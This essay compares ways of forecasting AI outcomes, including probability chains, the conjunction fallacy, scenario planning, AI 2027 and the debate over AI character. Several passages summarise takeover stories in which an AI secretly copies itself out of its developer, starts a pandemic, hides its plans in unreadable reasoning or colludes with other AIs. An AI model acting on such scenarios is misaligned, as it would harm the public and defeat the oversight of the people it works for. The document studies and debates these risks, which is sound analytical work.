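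Some who decline to choose between scenarios and step-by-step reasoning also argue that an AGI forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast chips were improving, and chip companies then adopted it as a target because they expected their rivals to meet it. A widely shared AGI date could similarly help people coordinate safety work, but it could also attract money that makes AGI arrive sooner. Because forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

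The review recommends starting with investments that are useful in every scenario, such as government staff who understand AI and can test it. The case for other policies depends on when AGI arrives. Adopting strict safety rules now makes sense if AGI is near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is far off. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments state such assumptions openly and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating such events as automatic triggers for policy changes. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

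The main objection to this approach is that governments can't afford to prepare fully for everything. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion, prevents £20 billion of damage in one scenario and does nothing in the others (invented figures). It is worth buying only if that scenario has more than a 5 percent chance. If the measure cost £10 billion, the chance would have to be more than 50 percent. An official who buys either one has made a judgement about probability, whether or not anyone writes it down. CFG decided against giving its scenarios probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously. But it had already made a rough judgement of probability when it excluded the scenarios it found implausible.

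Convergence Analysis, which promotes scenario planning, accepts this point. It says the ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most strategies will work only in some, so planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Sarma and colleagues also want more forecasting, but they would ask forecasters how likely an event is with a particular policy and without it, because a single estimate, such as 20 percent, is of little use to an official who wants to know whether the policy would change the odds.

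Rough odds are enough. In the £1 billion example, an official who thinks the chance is between 10 and 40 percent can go ahead without narrowing it down. Rough odds would also help planners update a set of scenarios. The Plateau scenario has AI progress levelling off by late 2026, but METR's measurements show it continuing. A planner who had given Plateau a 30 percent chance could now lower that figure and move money elsewhere, while a planner without a figure could only keep the scenario or drop it.

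### Knowing the end without knowing the path

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself out of the company that built it, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Sable then makes itself far more intelligent, invents microscopic factories that can copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

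They don't expect the book's story to happen. *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that they chose it because it was plausible and easy to write. It starts soon only because a later start would have meant inventing more technology. They also think a truly realistic story would seem less believable than theirs. Someone describing today's world in 1925, for example, would have had to explain social media and widespread obesity to people who had mostly never driven a car or listened to the radio.

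Yudkowsky and Soares do claim to know the ending. They call some facts about the future an "easy call", meaning that nearly every path leads to the same outcome. A beginner who plays chess against a top program can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the beginner can be almost certain of losing. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be in the same position against a superintelligence built with anything like current methods.

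To show that the opening doesn't matter, they sketch three others:

- Researchers find a way to give AI long-term memory, or to make it learn from much less data, and the resulting systems are far more general than any before.
- Progress stalls for years and people decide that AI was a bubble, until someone finds a better algorithm a decade later.
- There is no breakthrough at all. AI spreads slowly through the economy, people patch its faults as they appear, and on an ordinary Tuesday the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they act together.

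They say that ten or a hundred stories like these might persuade people better than one, but that they had no room for that many. They invite sceptics to write a detailed story of how things go well. They say that, in their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

This point is a useful correction to how people often argue about scenarios. A reader who finds the pandemic in the Sable story far-fetched has shown only that one route to catastrophe is unlikely. The same point also supports Soares's complaint that Carlsmith's long list of premises makes catastrophe look like the exception.

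Someone still has to show that the paths converge. The three openings differ in how superintelligence arrives, but they all assume that it is misaligned and that it wins. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 60 percent chance of winning. The chance of disaster once superintelligence exists is then 36 percent, however many ways people can think of for it to arrive.

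Having many routes matters more during the takeover. If an AI had ten independent plans, each with a 20 percent chance of success, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one would work. But that assumes the AI can keep trying after a failure, and a failed attempt might alert people and get it shut down.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept that the stories can't establish convergence. They write that the arguments in the first part of their book "ultimately carry the case". Those arguments are step-by-step reasoning, which critics can dispute. Kraus (2025) disputes them in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, and thinks the conclusion depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before superintelligence arrives.

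Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people ended up craving ice cream. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful could end up wanting something strange. Kraus replies that AI companies can watch training, stop it, test the results and make changes, which no engineer could do with evolution. They may also be able to use AI to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI capable enough to have useful ideas and safe enough to work with.

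Kraus approaches the question of who would win by reading the Sable story as a list of chances to stop Sable. Sable begins to think in a language its developers can't read, and they could have treated that as a warning. Better security might have kept it from copying itself or reaching the laboratories. Billions of other capable AIs might also exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those AIs to side with one another against people, but whether they would again depends on how hard they are to align.

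Kraus's third question concerns the story's weakest assumption, that society barely reacts. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still open when the book came out. Yet its developers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this implausible because by the time AI became so capable, people would probably have lived through job losses, scams and other alarming events.

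None of this shows that the outcome would be good. Kraus concludes only that both sides are too confident and that even a small chance of extinction is too high. So the book's main claim is itself a step-by-step argument, with a very high probability at each step, and readers have to judge the steps.

### Adapting to AI as it arrives

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise, shared by AI 2027 and the Sable story, that events depend mainly on how capable AI becomes. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they argue that people should think of AI as a tool that society takes up and shapes, rather than as something like a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

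Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) mainly argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a long chain of events separates a more capable AI from any effect on society. Benefits and harms come when people use the AI, they argue, which gives companies, regulators and the public many chances to influence the result. Even an AI that improves itself would face external limits, such as laws and the need for permission to act, that it couldn't remove by improving its own design.

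Narayanan and Kapoor also think technology is easier to predict than its social effects. AI companions, and the delusions some people developed after talking to flattering chatbots, surprised most observers. The widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived by September 2025, when the guide came out. They therefore want governments to stop relying on what they call "the false comfort of prediction" and build resilience, the ability to absorb and adapt to unforeseen harms.

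Others hold similar positions. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the same institute in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain that the debate about AI still follows the science fiction of the 1990s, and argue that even AGI wouldn't let bureaucracy do without people. Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, told a historians' conference in November 2026 that people are adopting generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary, even boring, way. He published the talk as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*.

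Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed their own position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new research organisation and places it between two groups they disagree with. One group expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. It includes many heads of AI companies and some of their fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. The other group treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and tries to protect them from AI.

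Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show what both groups miss. The first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly. The second replies that a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but they would then ask how to make drug testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. They take the same approach to risk, treating alignment as one defence among many. They think resilience is the most neglected defence and should become central.

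This position also contains a forecast. Governments that plan to respond to AI's effects as they appear are assuming that those effects will appear slowly enough for a response. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying so. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but couldn't have foreseen computers. They see no need to look further ahead because, in their words, "we reject 'fast takeoff' scenarios". Someone who gives a fast takeoff even a 20 percent chance can't dismiss it as easily.

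Sarma and colleagues show that the evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks that suited the AI, but did substantially worse than usual on tasks that didn't. A study of Danish workers found very little effect on the economy up to early 2024. This fits the view that adoption is slow, but it also fits the early stage of a much larger change, because companies have to retrain people and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Those who expect fast adoption add that today's figures are weak evidence about AGI, which might itself solve many of the problems of introducing it.

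In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, estimates how long it would take to release AGI and spread it through society, including the time needed to get past regulations and adapt it to particular jobs. He gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it takes less than ten. He grants that adoption is very hard, but by his estimates a policy that needs a decade to work has a 50 percent chance of coming too late.

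Some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. Sarma and colleagues note that a model able to help design dangerous germs is a concern as soon as it exists, even before it goes on sale. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does all its damage from inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count that as use, since the company uses Agent-4 for its research. But few of the people and institutions they rely on to influence the result could act.

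Resilience also takes time to build. Sarma and colleagues estimate that better unemployment insurance and retraining schemes would need years of legislation and administration, so a government that waits for mass job losses will not have them ready in time. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that most of their proposals are worth adopting however fast AI advances. Planners make the same argument for measures that work in every scenario. But a government still has to decide which proposals to adopt first, and that depends on how long it thinks it has.

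The 2026 essay gives more weight to the question of speed. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they want early warning if it starts to automate AI research. They think most existing tests are misleading because they use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on those tasks. They therefore asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The team plans to repeat the test regularly as models improve. If reviewers start to accept the papers, governments will have a warning, but how much they can do in response will depend on how fast the takeoff is from there.

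## Does added detail make a forecast better or worse?

A detailed story usually seems more likely than it is, but a long chain of premises can make its conclusion seem less likely than it is. Both are mistakes about conditional probability, and critics of AI forecasts sometimes avoid one by making the other.

Each detail a writer adds to a story lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, unless the detail was certain anyway. Suppose a story has ten details, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, even though a reader who checks them one at a time will probably accept them all.

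### Why details convince people

People often judge a combination of two events to be more likely than one of those events. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their most famous example, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

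In July 1982 they also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The pair of events can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because a suspension for any reason counts towards the first estimate. But the second group's average estimate was more than three times the first group's.

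The table shows this result alongside two similar ones. The flood question went to 245 students, and the other two went to the professionals. All figures are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.47% |
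| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be if there were an invasion than how likely it is that both will happen. Because the first probability is higher, it pulls up their estimate of the second.

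Adding a cause makes an event seem more likely, especially when the reader hadn't thought of that cause. In another of the experiments, students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, then ranked how likely the police were to find out various things about him. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The share was 50 percent when the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Takeover stories include many such causes. Someone who has never wondered how an AI could hide its plans may find a takeover much more believable after reading that Agent-3 thinks in a form people can't read.

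That reader isn't necessarily making a mistake. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The group that read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14 percent was too low. This can't explain all the results, because people in other experiments made the error even when they saw both options side by side. Still, a reader who finds a persuasive story 5 percent likely, but had given its ending only 1 percent, has to change one of the two numbers, because the ending must be at least as likely as the whole story.

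Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because a story makes an outcome seem more likely when it follows from a series of likely steps. For example, it is easy to imagine a careful plan succeeding. The plan could also fail in dozens of ways, each of which seems too unlikely to write about, but together these failures may be as likely as success.

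### What happened when experts imagined more futures

Consultants sell scenario planning to businesses partly on the promise that imagining several stories will help if a single one misleads. Philip Tetlock tested this on political experts by having them imagine many ways Canada might break up and many paths the Japanese economy might take. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006).

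Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent. The exercise had replaced the vague idea of Canada's disintegration with specific possibilities, such as Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces staying with Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. Each possibility became easier to believe, and the experts didn't lower their probabilities for the others to compensate. Their forecasts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

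Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, did worse than any other group when working on their own specialty, though they were otherwise the better forecasters. They presumably knew enough to fill in each story convincingly and were willing to take it seriously. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, avoided the error by dismissing the odd possibilities. This is only a weak reason to favor dismissiveness, because Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts strongly committed to a theory also tend to reject suggestions that history nearly went another way.

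A forecaster can make the probabilities sum to 100 percent by dividing each one by 1.58, which lowers a 30 percent scenario to 19 percent. But this assumes that the exercise inflated every probability by the same factor. If it inflated those of the most vivid scenarios more, they will still be too high.

The exercise resembles reading many AI scenarios. Someone who reads AI 2027, Clymer's story and Christiano's essay in one week may assign each a higher probability without considering how much probability that leaves for futures nobody has written about.

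### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky had long warned about added detail. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he described the Poland experiment and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. He later worried about people who overapply this lesson by listing many stages an event would have to pass through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities until the event looks almost impossible. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

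His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy* lists Silver's "six stages of doom", from a "free-for-all" among the candidates to an "endgame" at the party's convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying 50 percent across six stages gives about 1.6 percent, which rounds to 2.

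By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. If he had a 50 percent chance of passing each of the last two, his chance of winning the nomination should have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. He went on to win. His win alone can't show that the 2 percent forecast was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence, because it suggests that 50 percent was far too low for the late stages once he had passed the early ones.

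According to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016), Silver had raised the 2 percent to about 5 percent a month later. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported that he eventually admitted to making "a big mistake" by not basing his early forecasts on a statistical model.

The late stages were probably correlated because of a single fact about the party. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* recalls that analysts discounted the polls in Trump's favour because they had committed themselves to a theory known as "The Party Decides". According to that theory, support from within the party was a better guide than early polls. If the theory was wrong that year, it was wrong at every stage, and each stage was easier for Trump than it looked.

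A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an event has to pass five stages, and each looks 50 percent likely when considered separately. Multiplying gives 3 percent. Now suppose that a hidden fact affects all five. In half of all possible worlds the fact is favourable and every stage is 90 percent likely. In the other half every stage is 10 percent likely. Each stage still looks 50 percent likely to someone who doesn't know the fact, but the chance of passing all five is

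$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^5 \approx 0.30$$

The true figure is ten times the naive one.

Multiplication still works here if the forecaster conditions each stage's probability on the event having passed the earlier stages. The first stage is 50 percent likely. If the event passes it, the hidden fact is probably favourable, so the second stage is 82 percent likely. Passing both stages is strong evidence that the fact is favourable, so the last three stages are 89, 90 and 90 percent likely. These five probabilities multiply to 30 percent. The 3 percent came from using 50 percent for every stage, which ignores what passing the earlier stages would have revealed.

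Multiplying unconditional probabilities can also make the total too high. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an AI causes a disaster and a 50 percent chance that AIs win a struggle for control. If a disaster makes governments clamp down, the chance of AIs winning after one may be only 20 percent. The chance of both is then 10 percent, but multiplying the two unconditional probabilities gives 25 percent. So finding unconditional probabilities in a chain of premises isn't enough to tell whether the total is too low or too high.

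Yudkowsky describes two further errors that make the total too low. One is a reluctance to use extreme probabilities. If a forecaster splits something that is 90 percent likely into ten steps, each step has to be about 99 percent likely. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 95 percent will get a total of at most about 60 percent, and adding more steps could lower it further. The other error is forgetting that there may be several ways to reach the outcome. If a chain of steps has a 30 percent chance of holding, and the outcome would still happen in a tenth of the cases where the chain breaks, the outcome's probability is 37 percent. Carlsmith's reviewers made much the same objection.

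### Whether it deserves to be called a fallacy

Yudkowsky ended his post by recommending that nobody reason in stages at all. He linked to Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, calling it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman, writing as jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities had all been conditional. He said he had deliberately left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest, and that he had wanted to find that cryonics would work. He argued that listing the steps makes people think each of them through and protects them from excessive optimism about plans.

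One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out how even a careful estimate like Kaufman's can go wrong. Kaufman had given roughly a 3 percent chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. Such a surprising success would have some explanation, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be much more likely to develop the technology for revival. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to imagine that unexpected world and revise his later estimates to fit it, and do this for about 30 steps. Yudkowsky thinks people rarely revise enough for a surprise they have only imagined.

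In another comment, quoted from a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, a former Good Judgment Project participant recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but it fits Tetlock's advice to break problems down. The questions in those tournaments resolved quickly, so forecasters who estimated conditional probabilities badly would have found out, while nobody working on AI takeover gets that kind of feedback.

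The name "fallacy" is misleading, because the multiplication rule is correct and a single overall estimate isn't obviously safer. A forecaster who refuses to list stages can still overlook a hidden fact, and critics will find it harder to notice the omission.

### Both errors in the argument over AI 2027

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, compared AI 2027 to the Linda problem in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He thinks the scenario's effect comes from its storytelling and not from forecasting. He notes that the writers often change the subject to politics when they have no mechanism for a technical advance. For instance, they write that the president has seen Agent-3 in a briefing, which makes Agent-3 seem real without explaining how anyone could build it.

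Marcus then did the calculation he thought the writers should have done. He assumed that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, including reliable AI agents, unreadable reasoning, particular political choices, and humans who give in without resisting. He gave each a 5 percent chance, which he considered generous, and assumed for simplicity that they were independent. The chance of all eight happening is then about 4 in 100 billion, which Marcus concluded was far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

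Marcus is right that the exact story is very unlikely, and Kokotajlo agrees. But Marcus's figure of 4 in 100 billion is a clear case of the multiple-stage fallacy, because the eight conditions aren't independent. Several depend on whether AI can take over AI research, and a very capable AI would also find it easier to win without a fight. Suppose AI can take over AI research in one world in twenty, and that each condition is 80 percent likely in those worlds and 1 percent likely in all others. Each condition is then still about 5 percent likely overall, but the chance of all eight is 0.8 percent, or about 200 million times Marcus's figure. These numbers are invented too, and 0.8 percent is still low, but they show that Marcus's figure depends almost entirely on assuming independence.

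One of the conditions was that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, which Marcus thought unlikely. The AI 2027 team has since estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up for Anthropic in November 2026. That is at least as large as the speed-up Agent-1 provides in the story, though it may have come later. Anyone who gave the condition about agents a 5 percent chance should now raise their estimates for the conditions that depend on it, as well as removing its factor from the product.

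Marcus also used his number for a broader claim than it supports. He concluded that the chance of AIs replacing humanity in the next decade, as they do in the story's darker ending, was "indistinguishable from zero". But his number covers only one path on one schedule. He writes that a step not arriving on time would delay the timeline, which is different from preventing the outcome. He also couldn't promise that AGI wouldn't arrive within ten years.

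His point about delay is better than his arithmetic. If one step is late, every later step is late too, and delays add up. Max Harms makes the same objection from the opposite side of the debate in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He agrees with AI 2027 that AIs will probably take control and kill nearly everyone, but he thinks its method of repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect a project to go smoothly because each part of the plan looks feasible. In reality, progress can be disrupted when a president puts huge tariffs on chips, a superpower attacks its neighbour, or a crucial chief executive turns out to be a criminal. Each such event is unlikely, so a writer who always picks the likeliest next step will leave them all out. Some unlikely events could speed progress up, but Harms thinks not by as much as others could slow it down.

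The ten-step example shows how this affects dates. Suppose again that each step has an 80 percent chance of happening on time, that the steps are independent, and that each missed step adds six months. The path with every step on time has an 11 percent chance, at least four times that of any other single path, so it is the best choice for someone who has to write only one story. But the median outcome has two missed steps and ends a year late. For the same reason, Harms thinks that a story in which people lose control at the end of 2027 can be likelier than any other particular story, even though the median date is around 2030 or 2031. When he wrote, AGI forecasts on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027 and had a median in 2031.

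The AI 2027 team knew this. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Harms predicted that people would later judge the scenario too fast, and wished the writers had warned of this more prominently.

### Whether a story can stand for a family of paths

A defender of AI 2027 can answer Marcus and Harms by saying that nobody expects the exact story, and that it represents a family of similar paths, which is far more probable than any one of them. Suppose that only three of a story's ten details affect how it ends, and the other seven, such as the month, the company and the villain, are there to fill out the narrative. If each detail is independently 80 percent likely, the three that matter have a 51 percent chance of all happening, compared with 11 percent for all ten.

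Harms's expectations seem to support this answer. He thinks the leading companies will stay within a few months of one another, doubts that China will have stolen Agent-2 by February 2027, and expects Agent-4 to come later than September. He disagrees with the scenario on all these details and still thinks people are most likely to lose control in 2028. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, one of the scenario's writers agreed that the race was closer than the team had realised, but still thought it reasonable to expect that in a few years one company would lead by a couple of months.

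But the answer works only if someone specifies which paths belong to the family. People keep control in one of AI 2027's two endings, and Steven Veld's variation ends with a deal that leaves the Earth to people. If the family includes all of these endings, its probability may be high, but that probability doesn't show how likely a takeover is. If the family includes only futures in which AI takes over, by any route and at any date, AI 2027 describes one of them and provides little evidence about the rest.

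A loose definition also makes the forecast impossible to refute. If China steals nothing, the forecast's defenders can call the theft a minor detail, and they can say the same if no single company pulls ahead. To prevent this, the writers would have to say in advance which details are essential. One possible definition is that by the end of 2030 AI does nearly all the research at a leading company, the AI is misaligned and hides it, and the company keeps using it after seeing warning signs. This allows for delays, so it also meets much of Harms's objection. Marcus could also give each condition a probability and say which one he doubts. But a defender who lists such conditions has written a premise chain. The story helped to find the conditions, but the claim that the family is likely depends on their probabilities.

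### What reduces the errors

Small changes to a question can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the basic version, 65 percent of the students gave a higher answer to the second question. When students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31 percent. When they estimated counts out of 100 men instead of percentages, it fell to 25 percent. With both changes, it was 11 percent.

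A reader can treat a scenario the same way by imagining 100 possible futures. If each detail is 80 percent likely, 80 of them remain after the first detail, 64 after the second, 51 after the third and about 11 after the tenth. The reader can then ask what happens in the other 89, including how many reach the same ending by another route. This makes it harder to overlook the alternatives, which is a common mistake in forecasts built from a chain of premises. But counting imaginary futures is much harder than counting men in a survey, so the method may help less here.

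Writing several scenarios is a less reliable remedy, as Tetlock's experts found. Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers may anchor on one scenario even when they have several, and that extra scenarios can make it harder to tell which are likely. The scenarios may also share a mistake. Montgomery and Nelson cite an estimate that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

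Scenarios seem to do less harm when forecasters also have to keep their probabilities consistent. In Tetlock's later tournaments, some forecasters learned to develop scenarios and others learned probabilistic reasoning, with less than an hour of training a year. Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that the scenario training covered best and worst cases, but also included a rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. Tetlock told a class run by Edge (2015) that a training module of about an hour had improved accuracy by about 10 percent, though he thought practice was the main long-term cause of good forecasting. The 10 percent gain also doesn't show that writing scenarios was what helped.

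The simplest consistency check is to estimate the probabilities of an event and its opposite separately and see whether they add up to 100 percent. Someone who has just read a takeover story might give takeover 40 percent, then read an equally good story about people keeping control and give that 90 percent. The total is 130 percent, so at least one story was too persuasive. Premise chains tend to produce totals that are too low. A forecaster who lists six things that must all happen for a takeover might get 5 percent. If the same person lists everything that has to go right for people to stay in control, as Nate Soares suggested, the result might be 12 percent. The missing 83 percent must come from routes that neither list includes or from conditional probabilities that are too low.

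Tying scenarios to forecast questions, as Tetlock and Scoblic propose, lets forecasters check the scenarios against events. Suppose someone defines a family of scenarios like AI 2027 and gives it a 10 percent chance. They think AI is 90 percent likely to speed up a leading company's research by 50 percent before 2027 if the family is right, and 30 percent likely otherwise. Their estimate for the family should rise to 25 percent if the speedup happens by then and fall below 2 percent if it doesn't.

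This gives writers a reason to include some details and leave out others. The research speed-up is useful because it distinguishes the scenario from its rivals years before the ending. The 6–4 committee vote makes the story more gripping, but no one could check it until it was too late to use the warning. Forecasters also have to watch for details that share a hidden cause. If a speed-up in coding and a jump in METR's time horizons both come from the same advance, counting them as two independent confirmations would make the estimate too high.

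## Does the character of early systems decide what follows?

The dispute over AI character affects the choice of forecasting method. If early dispositions persist in later systems, a forecaster needs to know who builds the first AIs that automate research, how they build them, and what faults those AIs have. A chronological scenario is a good way to keep track of these details. If early dispositions fade, the forecaster can ignore the order of events and study the incentives that later developers will face.

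Some simple algebra makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose each AI in a series helps to train the next. Let $a$ be the chance that an AI is honest if its predecessor was honest, and $b$ the chance if its predecessor wasn't. The first AI's honesty then changes the chance that its $n$th successor is honest by

$$(a-b)^n$$

Suppose an honest AI has a 90 percent chance of producing an honest successor ($a$) and a dishonest AI has a 50 percent chance ($b$). These numbers are invented. The third successor then has an 84 percent chance of being honest if the first AI was honest and a 78 percent chance if it wasn't, so the first AI's honesty hardly matters to the forecast. If $a$ is 98 percent and $b$ is 5 percent, the chances are 94 and 14 percent, and the first AI's honesty matters more than anything else. Much of the argument about AI character is about the size of the gap between $a$ and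 $b$.

### The case that character matters

The philosopher William MacAskill and the takeoff modeller Tom Davidson think that choosing the character of AI systems is among the most valuable things people can work on today. In *The importance of AI character* (2026), they define character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shape, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. Their definition covers the trained network, the standing instructions a company gives the AI, any filters on its output, and groups of AIs that work together as one. Under this definition, an AI that rigidly follows a list of rules also has a character.

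Most of MacAskill and Davidson's argument is about the period before superintelligence, when AIs will do more and more of the work of governments, armies and companies. Some of those AIs will face situations that their instructions don't cover, or cover badly. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of an American nuclear launch. Protocol required him to report it, but he judged it a false alarm and didn't. In 1991 Soviet special forces refused an order to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering, and the coup against the government collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson expect AIs to face decisions like these. AIs will also influence people in small ways, for example when someone asks how to vote, and the effects could add up over hundreds of millions of conversations.

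They illustrate the point with pairs of short stories that differ only in the AI's character. In one pair, a general planning a coup tells the AI that manages a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. In the first version, the AI obeys the law itself but has no rule against creating other AIs that break it, so it does what he asks. In the second, it recognises the plan, refuses, and reports him. The country's future depends on whether an AI company thought to write a rule about what the AI may build, and nothing in the story requires superintelligence or a misaligned AI.

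The coup also shows that an early system's character could have lasting effects even if later systems inherited nothing from it. The company could fix the fault in its next model, but the general would already be in power.

MacAskill and Davidson think character could also change the odds of an AI takeover. Developers may find some characters easier to instil than others, and an aversion to holding power might be easier to train than a commitment to one very specific future. An AI with several independent safety traits might remain safe if training failed to instil one of them. An AI with the wrong goals but a strong dislike of risk might prefer cooperating with people to gambling on a takeover. If AIs took over anyway, some of the values their developers had tried to teach them might survive and make the result less bad.

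They are less sure whether today's choices will shape superintelligence itself. If those choices do, they write, drafting an AI's constitution is "like writing instructions to god". But they expect most of the effect to come before superintelligence.

### How much competition leaves open

MacAskill and Davidson also give the main argument against their view, that companies and users will keep an AI's character from mattering much. An AI that often refuses requests may lose customers and military contracts to one that doesn't. Companies might instead let customers choose the character, so that it reflects users' preferences. People can also ignore an AI's objections, change its instructions or retrain it. An AI adviser might nudge a company's decision about how much computing power to spend on alignment, but the company's leaders will make the decision. Market pressure will probably influence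 them far more than the adviser's character does.

The two authors accept that this greatly narrows the possibilities, but they give four reasons to think it leaves important choices open. Competition is often loose enough that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok can behave differently while their makers all stay in business. In a fast takeoff, a single company might lead the field, and there might also be no time for market pressure to eliminate choices that cost a company a little profit. Users often don't know exactly what they want, so someone who asks for help deciding how to vote, for example, would be content with many kinds of answer.

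Companies can also improve some of an AI's behaviour while losing almost no business. For example, constitutional crises are so rare that hardly any customer will choose an AI for how it behaves in one.

Their third reason is path dependence. People might come to expect AIs to have ethical commitments and be horrified when one helps with something wrong, or they might come to see AIs as tools that should do anything legal. Either expectation could sustain itself, because companies would build AIs to match it and the public would get used to those AIs. Regulation, training data and the habits of company staff could all reinforce whichever expectation came first.

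Finally, governments will make demands once AIs are powerful enough to threaten them, because no government wants an AI that would help to overthrow it. MacAskill and Davidson propose negotiating before this becomes urgent, to find rules that the people with power could accept. They call this compromise alignment.

The point about easy changes is the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on a fast takeoff or on AIs inheriting traits from other AIs. The point about loose competition is weaker if several companies stay within a few months of one another. Compromise alignment is more a plan than evidence that early choices will last. A forecaster can therefore rely on incentives to predict that companies will make AIs helpful with everyday work, but incentives are much less useful for predicting how an AI would answer the general, which may depend on a few employees.

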